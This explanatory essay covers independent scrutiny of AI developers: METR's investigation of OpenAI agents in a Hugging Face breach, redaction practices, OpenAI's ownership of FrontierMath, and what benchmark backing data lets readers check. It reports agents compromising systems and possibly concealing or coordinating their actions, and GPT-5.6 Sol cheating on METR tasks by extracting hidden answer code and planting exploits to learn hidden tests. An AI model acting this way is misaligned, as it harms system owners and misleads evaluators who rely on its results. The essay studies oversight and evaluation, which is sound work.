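METR had much less time to plan its work on the Hugging Face breach. On 28 July 2026 it published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and on 29 July it and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate this one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had seven questions to answer in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark they were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal.

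The agreement also left out some of the proposal's questions. The investigators would not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI chose the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, although related incidents had begun in training in May and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

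OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the third they received a broader, overlapping set, which brought the total to about 1,300, all with the raw chain of thought. They also had the agents' messages to one another and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. To analyse the data, they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model.

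The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data rather than search its systems themselves, so they needed to know whether it had given them everything relevant. They took 100 random messages and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check, because OpenAI would have found it hard to leave out a large group of transcripts without leaving messages that matched no transcript. It is weaker evidence about activity that appeared in neither the messages nor the transcripts.

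The three investigators had the data but couldn't read it all in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples and caught errors. They found no case of the model lying to them but admit they might have missed one.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. One redaction, noted in the text, removed some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model behind most of the agents. OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators edited the report's emphasis and tone in response.

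The changes to emphasis and tone are easy to criticize. An edit can keep the facts and completely change the impression they make, and readers can't tell whether that happened here without the earlier drafts. The investigators disclosed the edits, and they consider the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. They also had reason to value the relationship, because OpenAI's staff gave them time in a very busy period, met their requests for more data and let them return twice. Each return visit substantially deepened their understanding of the incident. If they had refused all feedback, they might have had to publish after two days with the poorer data.

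That defence is fairly convincing on tone, since the published report is critical. It does not answer the concern about limits on scope, which probably mattered more. To judge whether something similar will happen again, a reader would want to know how training produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's fixes will work. OpenAI described its own investigation in a separate report, which the outsiders neither saw before publication nor verified.

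| Arrangement | Who set the scope | Who could redact | Who could withdraw | Who approved the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic's reports set the subject, and METR chose what to challenge | Anthropic, in its own reports | Anthropic took part voluntarily | METR gave its own verdicts but couldn't publish some private answers |
| November 2026 study of Anthropic's research pace | A scope defined in advance, with some sensitive topics excluded | Anthropic, for any non-public information | Anthropic took part voluntarily | METR could publish its overall conclusions freely |
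| Frontier Risk Report | METR, after working out the process with the companies | Each company, for its own non-public information | Each company, silently, until it approved private facts for release | METR, after sending the companies a draft a week ahead |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI and the investigators by agreement, with dates set by OpenAI | OpenAI, for anything non-public except the general scope and terms | OpenAI took part voluntarily | The investigators, after edits in response to OpenAI's feedback |

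### What a redaction summary can assure

METR now uses a redaction summary statement at the top of reports like these to state whether redacted material mattered to its conclusions. The practice developed from less formal notes, such as Sato's 2025 reply to a reader about the GPT-5 report.

According to the statement on the Hugging Face report, OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text. The report may therefore leave out important information, as long as the text mentions the redaction. Wijk and colleagues say they worked with OpenAI to find wording both sides could accept for describing redactions. The statement at the top shows whether any important redactions remained that the two sides could not agree on how to describe.

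Such a statement makes it harder for a developer to mislead the public by deleting unfavorable evidence, because the reviewer has seen the deleted passage and can warn readers. The warning doesn't reveal the secret, but a regulator or journalist can use it to decide what to ask about.

METR's statements are also more informative because not all of them are clean. Its statement on the November study of Anthropic disclosed the heavy redactions, which gives readers some reason to believe METR when it reports no such problem elsewhere.

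The main weakness is that the reviewer decides what counts as important. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the removals didn't affect the statement. A reader with a different question, such as how one company monitors its agents, might have found those details more useful than the conclusions.

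A redaction summary also doesn't cover material that never reached the draft. It omits the unflattering claims that METR decided not to make, the changes to tone after the Hugging Face investigation, and a company that left before publication. It also omits what a developer leaves out of its own report without marking a deletion.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained an unusual example of a reviewer reporting on private evidence. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the report's honesty. The review described the report as mostly candid but criticized it for making one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published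 it. Because the company controlled both the reviewer and the decision to publish, this doesn't replace an outside review, but it shows that a report can omit something important even when nothing in it is redacted.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know what is missing. The same article says that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were not working from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting that caused this also turned off logging, so no monitoring system recorded the traffic. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use. Its February risk report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. METR's reviews covered other subjects and could not have been expected to find the problem, but a reviewer of the relevant section with the full, unredacted report would have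 missed it too.

Developers have reason to be cautious about showing reviewers more, because each organisation that holds their secrets is another place from which those secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk of leaks is a better argument for giving reviewers access on the company's premises than for denying them access.

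### Levels of assurance and rules for sharing findings

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an outside audit can support. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and depend less on the company's word. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of limited length and access, much like the outside evaluations that developers already arrange. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous verification by methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors, and is meant to give governments enough confidence to rely on the results in an international treaty.

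None of METR's arrangements comes close to the top of this scale. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days with records that OpenAI supplied. They tested whether the records were complete but couldn't collect their own. The November study of Anthropic went deeper, with 11 weeks of work and a wide range of internal data, but METR still depended on Anthropic to provide that data, and Anthropic withheld some of it.

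A higher assurance level would not necessarily give the public more to read, because the levels describe how much the auditor can verify, and redactions can still limit what the auditor passes on. In November, METR saw more at Anthropic than in any of its earlier reviews of the company's reports, but it could show readers less of the evidence that mattered. A system of assurance levels therefore needs separate rules for publication. Without them, the public could receive only a one-line verdict from an excellent audit.

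METR's 28 July proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, covers the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. By November METR had secured part of what an evaluator would want from rules on sharing findings. It had the right to tell readers that a developer had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

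That right helps the public only when there is a report. If METR and the developer announced each review when it started, with its subject and expected date, readers could see when a review had ended without a report and ask why. Some companies would refuse those terms. They could not refuse an audit required by statute, but METR's work has so far depended on voluntary agreements, and it may lose the access it needs if it insists on a stricter condition.

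## What happens when a developer owns the test?

A developer that lets outsiders read its private records also decides which records they see. A benchmark with secret questions should require less trust, because the developer hasn't seen the questions and so can't prepare a model for them. This protection is weaker if the developer bought the questions and can read most of them. OpenAI bought the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, and can read most of them.

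### OpenAI's commission

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and still runs it. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and nearly all of them remain unpublished. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a result, often a whole number, which Epoch's software compares with the answer key. This makes marking easy, but the software doesn't check the reasoning behind the answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model solving a problem that no earlier model had solved. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

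Problems like these cost a lot to produce. In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute says that it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.)

The paper that introduced the benchmark in November did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions. It explained both in January 2025, after critics raised the matter online and Fortune (2025)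 called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch's clarification sets out the main terms. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would own those 50 too and receive the statements, but not the solutions. Epoch could test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. It requested this before the November announcement and received it before the o3 announcement.

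Epoch was therefore freer to publish scores than many of OpenAI's outside testers are. But OpenAI owned the questions, much as it owns some testers' work product, and controlled when the public learned of its role.

### What the mathematicians knew

Many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to an online post that The Decoder summarises.

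Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch first wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. He added that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open, particularly toward the mathematicians. Epoch later clarified that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that "an AI company" was the sponsor.

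Both accounts can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming the company. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without saying which one. Under such a contract, Epoch could have told the others the same thing, and it has accepted that it should have been more systematic. But the clarification covers only the sponsorship, so it doesn't settle whether Epoch could also have told contributors that the sponsor would be able to read their solutions. Besiroglu's account suggests it could not.

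The access probably mattered more to contributors than the money. A mathematician might accept a company's money for an independent test but refuse to write problems that the company could use privately to improve its models, especially if she thought AI was already advancing too fast. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information.

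### A verbal promise

Besiroglu disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. This is weak evidence that the test was clean, because outsiders can't read a verbal promise and so don't know what it covers. Putting the problems and solutions into a model's training data would clearly break it, but testing dozens of experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever training methods raised the score might not. OpenAI would then have used FrontierMath to guide its research without training on it, which its competitors couldn't do.

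The promise is also hard to enforce. Training data is private, so Epoch would struggle to notice a breach, and if it did notice one, it would have no document to rely on. A written promise would provide that document but wouldn't help Epoch detect a breach. Developers can also train on test material by accident, since their datasets are too large for anyone to read.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. One of its researchers said the company downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the final version of the model. This is plausible because OpenAI announced o3 only weeks after Epoch announced the benchmark. OpenAI also knew that Epoch was preparing questions whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't have, so an inflated score risked public embarrassment.

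Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out set. That set was unfinished when OpenAI used the 25.2% score in its marketing. The public had a private test result, a promise and an honest-sounding explanation, all from the company selling the model or its contractor.

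### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that on 18 April 2025 Epoch released its own results for the version of o3 that OpenAI had just launched. The model scored around 10%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a better harness or let the model do more computation before answering. The difference might also come from the set of problems, since OpenAI used a version with 180 and Epoch used one with 290.

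The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Epoch later made ten problems public and stopped scoring them. If the other 170 all stayed in the set, and o3 had solved all ten of the removed problems, 35 correct answers would remain, or 12% of the later set's 290 problems. More likely, o3 had solved only two or three of the ten, and the score would then have been at least 14%.

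The amount of computation probably explains much of the rest. When announcing o3, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. ARC Prize, which owns another benchmark, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, reported that the same early model, o3-preview, scored 76% at a low computation setting and 88% after ARC Prize lifted its limits on computation.

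The fall from 25% to 10% is poor evidence of cheating, though it looks suspicious because OpenAI could see the test's answers. If o3 had memorised solutions, it would probably have remembered many of them in Epoch's test too. OpenAI's ownership of the test did not stop Epoch from publishing an unflattering score in April.

### The evidence from held-out problems

A better way to look for misuse is to compare a model's scores on problems its developer can see with its scores on problems the developer can't. OpenAI has since paid for a harder set, Tier 4, which originally had 50 research-level problems. Epoch published two as samples and tests models on the other 48. OpenAI could see 28 of those with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the statements and solutions of the remaining 20. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and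 its post on GPT-5.4.

| OpenAI model | Solved of the 28 problems OpenAI could see | Solved of the 20 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (best of two runs on each problem) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did at least twice as well on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, and Epoch found "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result.

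Epoch's conclusion is fair, but the pattern also suggests that the held-out problems are easier. If so, OpenAI could have gained some advantage on the other 28 and still scored lower on them. Suppose a model with no advantage would solve 10% of the visible problems and 50% of the held-out ones. A score of 25% on the visible problems would then be badly inflated, but it would raise no suspicion because it would still be below the held-out score. Models from companies with no access to the problems would provide a baseline. If Google's models showed the same gap between the two groups, the problems themselves would explain it. If Google's models did relatively worse on the 28 than OpenAI's did, that would be a reason to worry.

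On Tiers 1–3, the original and easier part of the benchmark, the difference went the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions it didn't have. Epoch found that this difference wasn't statistically significant. With so few held-out problems, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the comparison can't rule out a real advantage of 20 points. A held-out set of about 50 problems is too small to detect modest help, though it can expose wholesale memorisation of the answers.

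After technical trouble with its usual method, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the held-out problem statements to OpenAI's computers, but not Epoch's solutions.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Many of FrontierMath's questions or answers were wrong, a problem unrelated to OpenAI's access. When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had serious faults, such as an ambiguous statement or a mistake in the answer key. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and had to raise the scores of several models. On 11 May it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

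Epoch AI released the corrected set on 12 June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is six times the share Epoch had first estimated. Tier 4 had 12 corrections and seven removals. If a model lost the point on each of those 19 problems, it could have scored at most 62% on the old Tier 4, even with perfect mathematics.

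Secrecy probably helped the errors survive for 19 months, because few people could compare a question with its answer. OpenAI was the only developer that could check the answer key, so if a rival's model was marked wrong for a correct answer, the rival couldn't discover the mistake and object. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee sound questions either, as audits of public coding benchmarks have found.

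Epoch deserves credit for publishing the error rate, which cast doubt on years of its own scores. The correction also means that scores from before June, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old Tier 4, aren't directly comparable with scores from after June.

### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which it rounded up to 98% in its opening paragraph. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra appears to have solved all but one of the other 41, since 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that within days Astra had solved the remaining problem and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

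OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain this score. Even if all seven problems that Epoch removed were among the 20 held-out ones, 13 held-out problems would remain, and Astra missed at most one of them. This assumes that Epoch did not give OpenAI more of the solutions along with the corrections.

The scores OpenAI listed beside Astra's are less reliable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was listed at 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) in the first copy, 78% (32) about three hours later and 83% (34) the next day. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 34 correct answers to 33, then returned to 34. OpenAI said that such scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models properly.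 Forlini adds that developers usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards. Owning the test gave OpenAI no special control over these scores, and readers comparing companies would do better to use Epoch's.

### Who can see the problems now

In November 2026, Epoch still stated on its page for the corrected set that OpenAI had "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark". The page refers readers to a separate conflict-of-interest statement for the details. Before the correction, Epoch reported in its post on GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had access to every problem statement in Tiers 1–3, the solutions to all but 53 of them, and 28 Tier 4 problems. The corrections and removals must have changed at least some of those numbers.

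Epoch stated in 2025 that OpenAI owned the original 300 problems because it had commissioned them. OpenAI also commissioned the harder Tier 4 problems, so it probably owns them on similar terms. Epoch's later pages describe OpenAI's funding and access but not its legal ownership.

Epoch also has to protect the problems from every other developer, which makes testing awkward. To test a system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the system's developers agreed not to watch. The system solved 23 of 48, then a record for the old Tier 4. For a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch used a different hosting company for security reasons. The host returned so many errors that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3, which made the score less precise.

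### ARC Prize and the Erdős problems

ARC Prize owns its benchmark and tests commercial models on unpublished tasks. It calls this set semi-private because the tasks still reach the developers' computers during a test. The low-compute result for o3-preview qualified for the public leaderboard, and ARC Prize reported the more expensive run separately.

The test owner's independence affected what was published about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version in which models explore unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize confirmed that figure for one particularly powerful harness but also reported 63% with its standard one, so readers can see how much the harness contributed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends on whether a model finishes and on how few actions it needs compared with people.

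ARC Prize had some connection to OpenAI, which had invited it to present o3-preview's results at a promotional event in December 2024. A test owner that controls its questions may still want the publicity of a famous model's launch.

Epoch's newest benchmark avoids secret questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a public list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. No AI company had to commission them, and because nobody knew the answers, no sponsor can have private access to them. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Grading therefore needs no answer key, though someone could still make a mistake when translating a conjecture into Lean. GPT-6 Astra, which scored nearly perfectly on Tier 4,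 solved 3% of the Erdős problems, and the other four models solved none.

These problems will instead leak as people or machines solve them, because the proofs will appear online and enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This will work as long as enough problems remain.

Running the test isn't free either. Each model gets a budget of $300 per problem, or up to about $20,400 for all 68.

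### What each kind of ownership costs

Epoch AI has tried another way to raise money with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved problems. It offers to sell access to the programs that check solutions, on the same terms to everyone. Developers can still be the main customers, but none of them can buy exclusive access.

| Who controls the test | Funding | Secrecy | Outside correction |
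|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that commissioned it (FrontierMath Tiers 1–4) | One sponsor can pay for hundreds of new problems | The sponsor sees most of them and its rivals don't | Very little, because outsiders see only a few samples |
| An independent owner with a semi-private set (ARC-AGI) | The owner has to raise the money | No developer owns the tasks, but tested models receive them | Limited to the published tasks |
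| Nobody, because the problems are public (FrontierMath Erdős) | The questions are free, but every run costs money | None, so solved problems gradually lose their value | Anyone can examine a problem |
| An owner that sells the checking programs to anyone (Open Problems) | Buyers help pay for new problems | No buyer gets exclusive access | Anyone can examine a problem, and buyers can try the checker |

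Public unsolved problems look best in this table, but they suit only some subjects. Mathematics has many unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. There is no equivalent for most of what evaluators want to measure, such as whether a model will help an amateur make a weapon or hide its mistakes from a user. Somebody has to write tests for these things, keep them private and pay for both, and AI developers have the most money and the strongest interest in having them.

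A developer can pay for an evaluation without getting the rights that OpenAI got. xAI paid for Epoch's evaluation of its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, and Epoch noted that technical errors had spoiled eight of the 48 attempts.

A company will more readily pay for one test on those terms than for 300 new problems, for which it will expect something in return. Early access to the answers is the worst thing to offer, because it makes the company's own scores hard to believe. A sponsor could instead get its name on the benchmark from the first day, the same sample problems everyone else receives, and the full set once it is retired.

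## What backing data is released, and what can a reader check with it?

Whoever controls a test's results can release anything from a single percentage to every question and transcript. Each additional kind of material lets readers catch errors they would otherwise miss. The table lists these materials from least to most revealing.

| Material released | A current example | An error it lets a reader catch |
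|---|---|---|
| Average score | Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | A score that is impossible for the stated number of tasks |
| Score with uncertainty | METR's time horizons | Mistaking a lucky result for a better model |
| Item-level results | Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents | A faulty question, or a real difference that looks like noise |
| Code and harness | METR's analysis code | A mistake in the calculation |
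| Transcripts | Excerpts in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified | A success that came from cheating or memory |
| Full task set | The 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing test | Marking that rejects correct answers |

### Scores and error bars

A reader can check very little with an average alone. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each marked right or wrong, so a single run on the full set can only produce a multiple of 0.2%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Neither score is a multiple of 0.2%, so the developers must have averaged several runs or left out some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, uses 484 of the 500. Both practices are legitimate, but small differences between scores mean less when developers have followed different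 practices.

Error bars show readers how uncertain a result is. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's notes on the limits of the measure, one of its main designers says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. A reader who saw only "4 hours 49 minutes" would naturally assume the estimate was much more precise.

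According to the same notes, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate error bars suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A reader needs each model's result on each task to make these more precise comparisons.

### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks. Model A solves 140 (70%) and model B solves 150 (75%). A reader with only the averages has to treat the scores as two separate samples. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 4.5 percentage points. The five-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

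Now suppose the item-level results show that both models solved 130 tasks and both failed 40. Only the other 30 tasks help to compare the models. B alone solved 20 of them and A alone solved 10. If the models were equally good, each of the 30 would be like a coin toss, and the gap between the models would have a standard error of √30, or about 5.5 tasks. B's lead of ten tasks is about 1.8 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a gap at least that large less than a tenth of the time.

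If one model solves b tasks that the other fails, and the other solves c tasks that the first fails, the gap between their scores is (b − c)/√(b + c) standard errors. The models' average scores are 75% and 70% in every row below.

| Solved by B alone | Solved by A alone | Solved by both | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 105 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 130 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 2 | 138 | 2.7 |

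The top row assumes that one model's success on a task is unrelated to the other's. This is rarely true of real models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that different models' success across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73. A reader who has only averages will therefore often dismiss a real difference as noise.

Readers can do the calculation without special skill. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents free software that takes a spreadsheet of tasks, models and scores, calculates the uncertainty, and marks models that are statistically tied. Getting the data is harder, though some benchmarks release it. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, Simon Willison (posting as simonw, 2026) loaded 10,947 results into a database. They cover 27 combinations of model and agent software on 89 tasks.

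### Finding bad questions

Item-level results can also expose faults in the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an archive called OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Its creators used a check from school examinations, calculating the correlation between models' scores on each question and their total on all the others. Stronger models do better on a good question. One question in MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, had a correlation of 0.84, while two others had correlations near zero or below. Questions with such low correlations may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

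The researchers found a subtler fault in an older set of about 1,000 deduction puzzles. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, puzzles with the same answer largely fell into the same group. Nearly all the puzzles in one group had the answer "wolf", and all those in another had the answer "sheep". Models apparently got some puzzles right by favouring a particular animal, perhaps because people do fear wolves, rather than by following the argument. A reader who had only each model's average score could not have noticed this.

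Evaluators already have the responses, so they can prepare such data without running the models again. Their main work is converting and checking the files, and a common format reduces it. Somebody still has to pay to maintain a shared archive.

### Running the test again

Outsiders who have the code and harness can check whether a score depends on the software around the model. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, checked its own set-up this way before it tested other models on SWE-Bench Pro. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 results using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI.

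Such checks don't always succeed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own marking of individual answers with that of HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmark results. The marks agreed closely on some benchmarks but differed substantially on others, and on some of those, one set was consistently higher.

METR ran a similar comparison when it replaced its testing software, testing five models on the same tasks with the old software and the new (METR, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes were well within the error bars. But when METR compared the scores task by task, o3 and an older model, GPT-4o, had done significantly better with the old software. METR's error bars mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the test, and this uncertainty largely cancels out when a model attempts the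 same tasks twice.

### What METR has released

METR's time horizon is a good case for studying backing data because METR has released a lot of it and the result depends on many judgements. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for two hours, and models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do.

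To calculate it, METR first needs a human time for each task. For the original version, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by skilled people, lasting 2,529 hours in total. If several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. It then ran each model on each task about eight times (now six), marked every run as a success or failure, and fitted a curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

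Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon then has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. These figures are fairly realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%.

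METR calculates the error bars by recomputing the result 10,000 times, each time on a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs from its data.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the public part of HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the longer tasks.

| Material | What METR has made public |
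|---|---|
| Analysis code | All the code for the time-horizon calculation |
| Run results | Results for both versions of the task suite, including runs on private tasks |
| HCAST tasks | 11 of 78 task families |
| RE-Bench, a set of long research tasks | The tasks, with solutions in zipped files |
| Short tasks, up to 30 seconds long | None of the problems |

Outsiders can therefore check the calculation without seeing most of the questions. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor rebuilt METR's analysis, reproduced its main results, and then left out every task whose length METR had estimated rather than measured by timing people. The trend hardly changed. The contributor also found an apparent error in METR's data for their own task, where METR had listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

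The contributor next used only tasks that had never appeared online, to see whether models had learned the answers in training. The first attempt pushed the forecast date for AI that can do month-long tasks back to mid-2039. Because the data was public, METR's staff could find the contributor's error too. They replied that the filter had also removed all the short tasks, leaving too little data to fit a reliable trend. When the contributor restored METR's unpublished short tasks, the date moved to mid-2030, only about half a year later than in the full analysis.

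Outsiders can't fill gaps in METR's data by rerunning its code. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR has human times for only five of those 31 and estimates for the rest. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if the estimates are consistently too long or too short, METR may be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Rerunning the code with the same estimates would reproduce any such error.

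### Three results from the same runs

A record of successes and failures isn't always enough to check a result, because it may not show whether the model cheated. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

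METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. The interval is wide because excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks METR most needed. A fitted curve can locate the task length at which a model starts to fail only if the model fails often enough at some length. With β = 1, the three horizons would correspond to success rates of about 41%, 82% and 94% on a 16-hour task. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and whether the estimate is 11 hours or far above 16 depends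 on a few long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since a user who asks for working software gets little from a model that finds the answer key. But this could underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the runs with cheating avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it discards the most informative tasks. Counting those runs as successes is the hardest choice to defend, though it shows how high a score an evaluator could have reported without checking for cheating. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

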